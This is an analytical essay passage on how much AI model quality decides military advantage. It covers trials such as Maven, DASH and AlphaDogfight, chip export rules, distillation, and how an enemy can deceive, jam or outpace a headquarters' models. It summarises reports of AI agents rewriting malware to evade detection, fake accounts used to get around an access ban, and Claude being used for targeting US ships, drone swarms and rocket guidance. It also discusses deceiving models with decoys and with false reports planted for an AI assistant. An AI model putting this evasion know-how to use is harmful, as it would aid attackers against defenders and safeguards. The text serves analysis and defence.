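One example is the Real Time Regional Gateway, which the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepted signals with information from raids, satellite pictures and reports from the ground. Because this data was processed in Iraq, it reached troops in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks. The improvement came from the data, the infrastructure and the way people used them, without anything like a modern language model.

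A calculation with invented numbers shows why having the newest model may not be enough. Suppose the headquarters' side has a model that finds 90% of the launchers in the pictures, but only half its units have the model, and those units strike 60% of the launchers found in time. If launchers are spread evenly among the units, that side strikes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% of them. The opponent's older model finds only 75%, but 90% of its units have it and they strike 80% of the launchers found in time, so the opponent strikes 54%. Even with a perfect model, the headquarters' side would strike only 30%.

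Grossman and Goldman therefore prefer a "good enough" model in use to a better one in a laboratory. They note that in 2026 smaller, specialised models found some of the serious software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos had found. They also criticise the US Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 for concentrating on the most powerful new models without explaining which uses would give an advantage over an adversary.

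The theory is useful as a checklist but hard to test. Grossman and Goldman count Russia's fibre-optic cables as "better analytic infrastructure", although the cables do no analysis and mainly let pilots keep flying their drones. A category broad enough to include these cables could include almost any successful military technology after the fact. The Mythos comparison is also limited, since matching a stronger model on some vulnerabilities does not show that the smaller models would have found the rest.

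### When better models could outweigh everything else

One argument against the theory is that a sufficiently capable model could also improve the other factors in the calculation. It could write the software that installs it in more units, label new pictures, test updates and plan strikes so that crews act sooner. If the headquarters' side used its better model to match the opponent's 90% and 80%, it would strike 65% of the launchers, more than the opponent's 54%. A model that cut the time for an update from four weeks to three days would also change the result of the contest over disguises.

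An opponent with a large enough lead in AI might also use tactics that the weaker side could not understand in time to counter. Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from *Four Battlegrounds*, describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, in which AI changes battle tactics until people can no longer keep up. An OpenAI paper on international security mentions older technologies that shifted the balance of power, such as the steamships and quinine that extended the reach of European armies, but also stresses how uncertain AI's geopolitical effects are. These older technologies fit Grossman and Goldman's view in one respect, because European states needed ships, ports and supplies to benefit from them.

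Layton cites a US Army wargame in which a force with AI had about ten times the combat power of a force without it. If that meant ten times the effectiveness per unit, 32 units could match 100 under the square law. The gap should be smaller against a peer that also has AI. The RAND team suggests that the Me 262's nine-to-one advantage is probably about as large as any side can get against a sophisticated peer. That is a reasonable guess from past wars, but in none of them could one side's machines do most of its planning and engineering far better than the other side's.

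Physical limits would still constrain the side with better AI. Even a brilliant plan does not make shells fly faster or add missiles to a stockpile, and it may be based on incomplete information. A large gap in AI would therefore probably show first in cyberattacks and planning, which consist mostly of software and decisions, and later in fighting that depends on factories. The RAND team thinks the advantage might go to the side that best manages the change to new ways of fighting, rather than the side with the best algorithms.

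The size of the gap needed depends partly on how long each side takes to put a new model into service. Suppose one side's developers are six months ahead, but its military needs nine months to test, approve and install a model, while the other side's military does this almost at once. The first side's forces then have models three months behind their opponent's. If the developers' lead grew to 18 months, the same forces would have models nine months ahead.

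## Evidence on AI advantage between peer militaries

Nobody has measured how much AI changes the outcome of a battle between peer militaries. Armed forces have measured narrower things, such as how many people it takes to choose targets and how fast software can write a plan.

### Staff saved in the XVIII Airborne Corps

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys quickly to crises, developed its version of the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to firing units, first in simulation and later with live rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with about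 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

That is a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets. Satellites and networks also improved a great deal in the years between. The count of 20 covers only the targeting cell, not the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped build the system. Probasco relied on interviews and one exercise that the research team watched in June 2023, and withheld details of a system still in use, so outsiders cannot check how the two cells were judged equal.

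It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. Maven's models highlight images for analysts, but the software also sends each request from the analyst to the decision-maker and on to the guns, much of which staff without it do by hand. The corps's deputy commander said soldiers can now pass a target digitally in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET. Ordinary software without AI could probably have produced a good part of that gain.

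Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared the work equally and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, expect similar savings in planning air operations. American staffs plan daily air operations on a 72-hour cycle, and assigning aircraft to targets takes 12 to 18 of those hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut this stage to a few hours, including human review. They base this projection on delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS, which use software to solve a similar scheduling problem but don't operate under enemy fire.

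### Planning trials with the US Air Force

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that compared AI tools with human staff. In the second, staff and software had to work out how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The third, in September, added problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal.

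| Trial | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | No figure | Seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

The first two rows come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The third comes from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), an official Air Force article.

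Accounts of DASH-2 differ on how good the AI's plans were. A general on the project told reporters that some of them would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War said the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be true, since people also write plans that fail. The department added that, in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

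Subtle errors reduce the gain in speed because somebody has to find them. Suppose 70% of plans are sound and an officer needs two minutes to check one. Checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three plans. An officer who stopped at the first sound plan would need about three minutes on average, which is still a large saving, provided the officer recognises a bad plan.

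The 97% in DASH-3 is the best result among several AI tools, compared with the typical human result. The humans were also at a disadvantage. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The humans had to read about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The AI tools received the same documents, but the company behind the best one had reworked every spreadsheet and text so that its software could use them. On familiar problems with real data, the gap might be much smaller.

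None of the tools was ready for use, and writing options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If all 13 steps took three hours, cutting this step from 19 minutes to 1 minute would save 10% of the total. The trial also had no opponent using its own AI to plan against the participants, so it measured the speed and quality of planning rather than the chance of winning.

### Mock dogfights

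Air combat is one of the few areas where AI has directly fought people. In August 2020, in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. A program only as good as the pilot would win all five fights about one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the program knew exactly where the other aircraft was, which no real sensor can guarantee. The fights were also at close range with guns only, while most modern air combat starts with missiles fired from much farther away.

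Later tests used real aircraft. In September 2023 an AI program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard, in close-range mock combat against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 but did not say who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI program from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in longer-range exercises, including one against another real Gripen. These flights are good evidence that AI can safely control a fighter in complicated manoeuvres. They don't provide a win rate, and a one-on-one duel leaves out the radar aircraft, tankers and ground crews that determine how many fighters a side can put in the air.

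### RAND's four competitions

The January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues divides warfare into four basic competitions and examines how AI might shift each. The previous section's arguments about cheap drones and decoys come from its analysis of two of them, quantity against quality and hiding against finding. The other two are centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

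The competition over command is about where to make decisions. A headquarters with good AI could follow thousands of units at once and direct them closely, which favours central control. AI on each drone or in each small unit could instead let them act sensibly on their own, which helps when communication links fail. Maven supports both approaches, because it gathers data from many sources into one system but also gives a corps access to satellite data that artillery staffs used to struggle to get.

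Some evidence on cyber competition comes from real operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's own models, describes a Russian-speaking group that it links to Russian state espionage. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. Each new detection used to slow attackers down because people had to rebuild the tools. Anthropic thinks attackers can now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write them. But defenders can also automate their work, and a company's account of attackers it caught does not show which side is ahead overall.

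Burdette and colleagues conclude that the US military might have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates to make full use of AI. They describe their work as a framework and a preliminary assessment. It helps identify which advantages could matter, but its forecasts are based on reasoning rather than trials between AI-equipped forces.

### American and Chinese models and chips

At the end of 2026, the strongest public AI models are American. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The true gap may be larger, since the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

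Being open-weight makes up for some of the lag, because a military can run such a model on its own computers, adapt it with secret data, and keep using it if the supplier objects. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report used both kinds of model, writing software with Claude and connecting that software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic found links to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The software had about 16 modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and its default scenario became a set of 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic gives no evidence that the PLA uses the software, but the case suggests that Chinese engineers can also benefit, in part, from an American lead in public models.

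Access to chips affects how quickly China can catch up and how many people can use a model at once. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In May, BIS reminded exporters that chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries also need a licence, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

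Chinese companies could still rent the chips through data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. Data centres already above that amount have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

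The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so 760 is far too few for that, but it is enough to run a large model for many users. The rule counts data centres together if they work as one network, which makes it hard to train a large model by spreading the work across several centres. A customer that only wants to run models could perhaps still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centres.

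The rule therefore affects China's future models more than the military AI it already has. It has little effect on the small models on drones, which run on cheap chips. Its effect on the gap is unknown, because it had been in force for only about two weeks by early December.

### Copying models through their outputs

A developer with fewer chips can save effort through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers normally use this method to make smaller models from their own larger ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

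Anthropic says it has detected campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. The campaigns used networks of fake accounts to get around its ban on use from China, and many tried to obtain the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than answers alone. The daily averages below assume that the campaigns ran throughout the periods given.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
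|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are one company's figures about its competitors, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* treats the copying as an accusation. Anthropic can see traffic on its own service, so the counts are probably sound. Identifying who ran the fake accounts is harder, although the company says it is highly confident in its attributions. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a model improved by training on them. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns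 collected, but the Chinese companies have capable researchers and might have closed part of the gap without copying.

A company that copies a rival's AI model can stay fairly close behind, but it needs another way to get ahead. The new model learns from one that is already public, and its developers still need time and chips to train it. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

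According to Anthropic, copying also exposed some of China's own military information. Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the PLA and had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities. DeepSeek did something similar with requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. A military that avoids American models for security reasons might still be sending its data to an American company.

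### Data, fielded systems and combat experience

The American advantage in models is less useful where data is missing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name access to data as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in the US military, ahead of writing the software. In their example, a target needs four missiles of a certain type, and the software finds two F-35s that can carry two each and two pilots who are free. But the pilots' qualifications are in a squadron's files, so someone has to contact the squadron to check that they may fire that missile. A better language model would not help without those files. Delivery companies have this kind of information about every van and driver.

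China seems to have a similar problem, since its officers worry that data is scarce. Wang and colleagues present integration as the key to China's goals for AI. It is hard to say which military has better data because the most useful collections are secret.

There is more public evidence of military AI in use by the United States than by China. Every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field) had Maven licences by early 2026. The evidence for China comes mostly from exercises and requests to suppliers, though the PLA is secretive and outsiders may be underestimating it.

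The difference in experience is clearer. China last fought a major war in 1979, while the United States has used AI in a large air campaign against Iran. That campaign gave American staffs practice under real pressure, but it is weak evidence about a war with China, because Iran could not threaten American headquarters, satellites and networks as much as China could. It is also a limited test of the models. Reuters could not determine how the US military used Claude in the first strikes, according to the article reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026).

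Russia has no model to match the leading American or Chinese ones, but its forces have years of experience fighting an opponent that also uses AI. Russia also steals technology. The espionage group in Anthropic's report took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system from a manufacturer and spent several days working out how the product was built. A separate team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones and trained a recognition model on Ukrainian combat videos. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not think this team was part of the Russian state, and could not verify its claims of government funding.

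### An Iran-linked user and American ships

Anthropic also found a user linked to Iran who used Claude to prepare targeting recommendations against US naval forces. The user built software that compiled public information into handbooks. The handbooks included names of American personnel from the captions of published photographs, identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. The user also had Claude write scripts for searching commercial satellite images and collect known security flaws in equipment used on ships. Anthropic banned the account and informed the authorities. It did not report any resulting attack.

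Bresnick and Probasco cite the same report for the claim that Iran used commercial models to find and target American bases, but this case concerns ships, which are harder to hit because they move. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 222 kilometres in six hours. If its course is unknown and its last public position is that old, it could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece. A handbook can help an attacker decide which ships matter and what to look for. To hit one, the attacker also needs a recent position, a missile with enough range and a way to steer the missile as it nears the ship.

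The case still shows that a weaker country can use a strong model without being able to build one. The United States and a user linked to its enemy both used Claude, although the American side could combine it with classified data and a much larger force. Banning an account removes access only until the user finds another and does not delete the handbooks, and with an open-weight model there is no account to ban. Allies may also help a weaker country. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, says the AI in Russian drones and the tactics for using it could reach Iran.

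How much the model helped is uncertain. A few analysts with search engines could have compiled similar handbooks more slowly, and Anthropic did not compare the user's work with what the same person could have done alone. Anthropic also knows only about the users it detects. Its case from Yemen suggests the limits of this help. A group there used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for a rocket. The group then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours why it had failed.

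### How much a better model is worth

Some American institutions treat AI as close to decisive. *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), from the US think tank SCSP, states as today's working theory that US forces will not succeed against China or Russia without widespread adoption of AI. This claim concerns adoption and does not imply that the side with the best model wins. OpenAI's paper on international security comes closer to that view, arguing that general-purpose technologies, such as the marine chronometer and the electric telegraph, and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. But those technologies spread over decades, while the American lead over the best open-weight models is a matter of months.

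The trials mostly support the view that organisation matters more, at least for a lead of that size. The best tool in DASH-3 had the best-prepared data. Maven's first test with the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2020 did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. In between, soldiers and developers worked in 90-day cycles, each ending in an exercise that quickly exposed faults. Commanders measured progress by how efficiently the corps could handle targets, and they let the developers change direction when something failed. Probasco calls the result perhaps more an organisational feat than a technical one. This fits Grossman and Goldman's argument that the race to deploy AI is the wrong one.

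None of this evidence cleanly separates the effect of better models from the effect of training with them, because image-recognition models also improved between 2020 and 2022. A better test would give four teams the same problems. Two teams would use the newest model and two would use a model from a year earlier, and only one team in each pair would have trained with its tools for several months. If the trained team with the old model regularly beat the untrained team with the new one, a commander would know to spend the next dollar on exercises. No published trial appears to have done this. The result would apply only to gaps of about a year, and a much larger lead could work differently.

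Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. If the corps reached its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, and one in ten led to a strike with two rockets, it would fire 200 rockets an hour and use up a stock of 10,000 in just over two days. AI could help plan deliveries, but once the stock ran out, the corps could fire only as fast as factories made new rockets.

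## How the three kinds of threat combine in one operation

An enemy that wants to protect its launchers during a six-hour missile offensive can deceive the models a headquarters uses, cut the headquarters' links and act faster than the headquarters does, all on the same morning. Some of these attacks make the others more effective.

### How one attack helps another

Cutting the radio link forces the headquarters to fall back on a smaller recognition model on each drone. That model is weaker and probably easier to deceive, because it works from one drone's pictures, without the patrol reports and other sensors that the staff would normally compare. The enemy is also more likely to have taken a copy of it from a downed drone, which launcher crews could use to test their netting. Backup language models can have a similar weakness, as Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 showed.

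The Modern War Institute article points out that an adversary who knows how a model reaches its decisions can predict the other side's responses or avoid them. With a stolen copy of the assistant that ranks the valleys, the enemy could also work out which valleys the drones will probably search first.

Losing computing power slows retraining. In the earlier contest over disguises, the crews changed their netting every two weeks, and a headquarters that delivered a new model in one week found 53% of launchers on average. If training takes one of those seven days and a missile destroys nine-tenths of the training computers, training takes ten days instead and the update takes 16. Every new model then arrives after the crews have changed their netting, and the share of launchers found falls to 30%. The strike would not help in a six-hour offensive, but in a long war it would keep each disguise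 effective for longer.

An opponent with better AI may also find weak points sooner. If a headquarters moves every two days and an enemy needs three days to map its network, the headquarters will have moved before the map is finished. If AI cut the mapping to one day, the enemy would have an accurate map for the second day of each stay. The enemy would still have to collect the necessary intelligence within that day, which a better model cannot do by itself.

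Deception can delay the headquarters even when it fails. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* describes inflatable launchers designed by Viktor Talanov. A drone operator who correctly suspects a decoy still has to resolve that doubt. In the launcher hunt, a strike normally lands 20 minutes after the photograph, and the crew leaves after 25. Six more minutes spent deciding whether the launcher is real would make the strike a minute late.

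### The combined effect on the launcher hunt

Suppose the headquarters has better models than in the earlier examples. The main model correctly identifies 90% of the launchers it sees, and the fallback model identifies 75%. The main service is up 95% of the time, and the headquarters acts on 80% of its findings in time. The share of launchers it strikes is

(share of time up × main accuracy + share of time down × fallback accuracy) × share acted on in time

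With no attack, this is (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.75) × 0.80 = 0.714.

| What the enemy does | Main service up | Accuracy, main and fallback | Acted on in time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 90% and 75% | 80% | 0.714 |
| Attacks the infrastructure | 50% | 90% and 75% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Deceives the models | 95% | 80% and 40% | 80% | 0.624 |
| Does both | 50% | 80% and 40% | 80% | 0.48 |
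| Does both and also acts faster | 50% | 80% and 40% | 50% | 0.30 |

The infrastructure attack alone lowers the headquarters' performance by 0.054, and deception alone lowers it by 0.09. Together they lower it by 0.234, which is more than the sum of 0.144. During an outage, the headquarters relies on a fallback model that is 15 percentage points worse than the main model. Deception widens that gap to 40 points, so the same outage does almost three times as much harm.

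If the disguises lowered the fallback model's accuracy by only ten points, as they do for the main model, the two losses would add up and the success rate under both attacks would be 0.58. Making the fallback model as hard to deceive as the main one would let ten more strikes in every 100 succeed, even if the headquarters could do nothing about the jamming.

Combined threats can do only about as much harm as the sum of their separate effects. A faster opponent alone would reduce success from 0.714 to about 0.446, a loss of 0.268. Adding the three separate losses gives 0.412, almost the same as the loss of 0.414 from all three together. Jamming and deception do more harm together than separately, but an overlap cancels this extra harm, because being too slow to strike a launcher makes no difference if the model had already missed it.

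The table also assumes that launchers are equally likely to be out whether or not the main service is working. An enemy that controls the jammer can do better by sending its launchers out only during outages. Only the fallback model can then detect them, because no launchers are out during the half of the time when the main service works. Success falls to 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, even without a faster opponent.

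### Two hours at the headquarters

The staff see a series of small problems, not these percentages. On a morning when the enemy has ten launchers out, those problems might unfold as follows.

At 05:00, the drones' video breaks up and stops. The signaller on duty, who has replaced a faulty antenna cable twice this month, sends a technician to the mast.

By 05:10, the drones have switched to their own models and are sending short position reports. The staff have practised this and are not worried.

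At 05:40, the list contains four launchers. Nobody knows that ten are out. The fallback model normally finds seven or eight out of every ten, so the analyst concludes that the enemy has sent out only five or six.

The missile launches start at 06:00. Radar traces them to ten sites, six of which were not on the list. The analyst blames the smaller model and the morning mist for the six omissions.

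At 06:20, the video returns because the enemy has switched off its jammer so that nobody can locate it. The technician has just tightened the cable, so the team assumes that fixed the problem. The main model finds eight launchers.

At 06:40, strikes on four of the crews hit empty ground because the opponent's planning software has shortened the time each crew stays in one place. The artillery officer knows only that the strikes were late and tells the battery to hurry.

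At 06:50, the video stops again, and the signaller orders a new cable.

By 07:00, with five hours of the offensive left, three people have each found a reasonable explanation for one problem. The signaller blames a bad cable, the analyst blames a weak model, and the artillery officer blames a slow battery.

### Finding the cause

The first result of jamming, deception or a faster opponent is that the headquarters destroys fewer launchers. All three also resemble ordinary faults. The U.S. Army's *'Space kits' help Soldiers recognize jamming on comms devices, networks* quotes Captain Zeke Clayson, who ran a training programme for units at the Army's combat training centres. Clayson was most concerned that units did not recognise GPS jamming and immediately blamed the equipment or its operator, a mistake Clayson had seen degrade a whole brigade's operations in training.

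AI adds more innocent explanations for a failure. According to the National Academies, a model can slowly get worse because the landscape changes or dirt builds up on a sensor, and an update to the sensor's software can also affect it. Kunertova warns that as military AI systems become more complex, accidents will make foreign interference harder to detect.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental model that was right only 25% of the time but was confident that it was right 90% of the time. Its developers had given it the wrong training data, and no enemy was involved. A headquarters that investigated only when confidence scores were low could miss this kind of failure.

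The staff need checks that give different results for different causes.

| Check | Broken or jammed equipment | Deception | Faster opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the pictures that arrive | Fewer than usual | Usual number | Usual number |
| Photograph a friendly truck that the model knows | Missing or poor picture | Correct label | Correct label |
| Look at pictures of places from which missiles came | Few or no pictures | Launchers with the wrong label | Launchers with the right label |
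| Compare the time of each strike with the launcher's departure | Late when the report was late | Usually no strike | Late although the report was on time |

Further tests can separate causes within a column. If a radio's noise stops when the operator disconnects the antenna, the noise was coming from outside, though possibly from a friendly transmitter. If the model's scores on a saved set of pictures change, a faulty update or an intruder has changed the software. If the scores stay the same, the staff should look at what the drones are photographing. A disguise can lower the results overnight, whereas dirt and changing seasons usually do so gradually.

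Tracing launchers back from their missile launches is probably the most useful check, because it does not depend on the model to find them. Suppose the staff do this for 100 launchers after several days of the full combined attack. They struck 30. The main model missed ten, the fallback model missed 30, and the headquarters found the other 30 but acted too late. Without the attack, they would have struck about 71 and found 18 too late, while the main model would have missed ten and the fallback one. The main model misses a larger share of the launchers it sees during the attack, but it sees only about half as many, so its total misses hardly change. Staff who counted only those misses would think nothing was wrong. To count the fallback model's misses, they have to wait for the drones to land and look at the pictures stored on board.

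The timing of the problems is another clue. If bad cables, poor detections and late strikes each happen independently in one two-hour period out of ten, all three will coincide by chance in one period out of 1,000, or about once every 12 weeks. A coincidence that rare is worth investigating, but only someone who receives all three reports can notice it. It would not prove an attack, because one storm could damage the antenna, blur the pictures and delay the guns.

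### The deception before Normandy

The Allies combined false information with attacks on sensors before they landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944. In Operation Quicksilver, they invented an army under General George Patton that appeared to be preparing to invade near Calais. The Modern War Institute article compares this with data poisoning, because the Allies corrupted the information the Germans used to decide where to concentrate their defences. It is at least as similar to planting false reports for an AI assistant to read, because German officers already knew how to judge where an invasion might come and the Allies gave them false evidence.

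From March, Allied aircraft also attacked German radar stations along the coast. To avoid revealing where the Allies would land, they attacked at least two radars outside the invasion area for every one inside it. According to the Allied air commander, only nine radar installations were working as the fleet approached, in an area that normally had 92.

That night, British bombers created two false fleets by dropping strips of metal foil. The main coastal radar could not separate objects less than about 480 metres apart, so the crews dropped a bundle every 400 metres and the echoes merged. The aircraft flew in loops that moved towards France at about the speed of ships. Other aircraft jammed the radars to hide the real fleet, but jammed only lightly in the east so that German operators could see the false fleets.

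One of the false fleets, Operation Glimmer, clearly had an effect. It headed for the Boulogne area and set off an invasion alert between Calais and Dunkirk. At 10:15 the next morning, about six hours after the operation ended, a German headquarters was still recording unconfirmed reports of ships there. The larger fleet, Operation Taxable, drew some searchlights and gunfire, but a later search of German records found no report of it.

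Griffiths (2015) concluded from formerly classified documents that the deception operations as a whole played a major role in the success of the landings. The false fleets drew only a limited response, which the historian Mary Barbier attributes partly to bad weather and the complexity of the plan. These views are compatible, since a deception can succeed overall even if one of its parts goes unnoticed.

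Normandy is a good analogy for combining deception with attacks on sensors, although the Allies were deceiving people rather than trained models. It is a weaker guide to war between equals. The Allies controlled the air over the landing area and were reading many German messages, so they knew unusually well what the Germans believed. They restricted their jamming of German radios to avoid losing those messages. The enemy in the launcher hunt would be unlikely to learn as much about the headquarters.

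### Decoys and jamming in Ukraine

Russia's air attacks on Ukraine combine large numbers, decoys and, more recently, jamming. According to RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), hundreds of attack drones and decoys usually arrive first to probe and saturate the defences. Tens of cruise missiles follow, along with a smaller number of ballistic missiles, which only Ukraine's scarcest interceptors can stop.

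*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were attack drones, so about 40% were decoys. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that a decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed-136, and that Ukrainian air defences cannot tell the two apart.

Russia has also fitted jammers to the back of some attack drones to disrupt the small interceptor drones that chase them. In principle, the decoys use up interceptors while the jammers protect the drones that carry explosives. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) cites a US analyst who thought the early results looked mixed.

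Large attacks have overwhelmed the defences less often than the idea of saturation suggests. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), Ukraine intercepted 87% of drones on average in February, and at least 89% on each of the four nights when Russia sent about 400. Up to 44 drones could still get through on such a night, and these figures predate the reports of jammers in May. Cheap interceptors help because a defender that used expensive missiles against every decoy would soon run out. Some interceptors cost as little as $2,000, about the same as a decoy.

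These attacks are only partly comparable to the launcher hunt. They show how decoys, jamming and large numbers of drones can work together against sensors and crews. However, they do not show that the decoys fool an AI model, and the defenders are trying to shoot down drones rather than find hidden vehicles.

Ukraine uses decoys against Russia too. According to a Kyiv Post report reproduced by Low (2026), some imitate missiles on radar. Russian crews that fire at them waste ammunition and reveal their positions, which Ukraine can then attack. The same thing happened to the Blue force in the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe. Chinascope (2026) summarises a People's Daily article predicting that AI-run electronic warfare will draw fire onto decoys while real forces use the gaps.

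Another Ukrainian operation shows how hard a pattern of attacks can be to recognise. Ukrainska Pravda's *Reaching Moscow* (2026) describes Operation Polyphemus, in which a team of six destroyed about 20 small radars in Russia's Bryansk region over several months, opening a route for long-range drones. The unit deliberately kept the team small, and for a long time the Russians did not see a pattern. They replaced the radars and placed jammers nearby, but the team kept destroying the replacements. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Falco suspects that the local Russian commander was afraid to admit that so few people were responsible. The account comes from the unit that carried out the operation, but the same thing could happen at the headquarters if the signaller would rather order another cable than report a jammer.

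### Why combined plans often fail

The more parts a plan has, the more likely it is that one of them fails. If an operation needs four steps to work and each has an 80% chance of working, all four will work only 41% of the time. Early in the invasion of Ukraine, Russia failed to suppress and destroy Ukraine's air defences, a task that requires finding radars, jamming them and striking them before they move. As a result, according to RUSI, most of Russia's fighter aircraft could not meaningfully affect the war on the ground.

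Ukraine has had trouble coordinating its forces too. RUSI found that Ukraine's procedures for choosing targets and assigning missions had limited what its fighters could do against targets that soon move. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) reports that pilots can now divert to a radar or launcher without waiting for central approval, which may help. China might have similar difficulties. Wuthnow doubts whether its command system can handle fast, combined attacks, as do Jones and colleagues.

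A plan can also go out of date as the defender adapts. According to figures from Ukraine's armed forces in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, guided GMLRS rockets hit their targets nearly 70% of the time in 2022, about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025. If one hit is enough and each rocket's chance of hitting is independent, a 90% chance of success takes two rockets at the 2022 rate and 28 at the 2025 rate. A planner who still relied on the 2022 figure in 2025 would fire too few rockets and send the drones towards a radar that was probably still working.

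The attacks can also interfere with each other. Jamming warns the headquarters that something may be starting, so analysts may inspect the pictures more carefully just when the enemy wants them to trust the model. Jamming may also disrupt the enemy's own radios. Kunertova notes that the effects of a cyberattack can be difficult to assess in real time. An enemy commander waiting for a cyberattack to blind the headquarters may therefore not know when it is safe to send out the launchers.

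Simple combinations avoid some of these problems. Netting, for example, can stay on a truck all day without anyone timing it. One attack can also make another easier without close coordination. Ukrainian strikes on oil and gas sites have led Russia to move air defences deeper into the country, and RUSI reports that far more Ukrainian drones now get through to supply routes near the front.

Suppose the enemy's jamming and disguises each have an independent 70% chance of working. Both will work only 49% of the time, but either one helps the enemy by itself, so the headquarters would strike an average of about 57 of every 100 launchers, compared with 71 if the enemy did nothing. The enemy would take a much larger risk by relying on the jamming and sending its launchers out without disguises, because if the jammer broke down, the headquarters would strike about 71 of every 100.

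## Planning and testing against all three, and what the division omits

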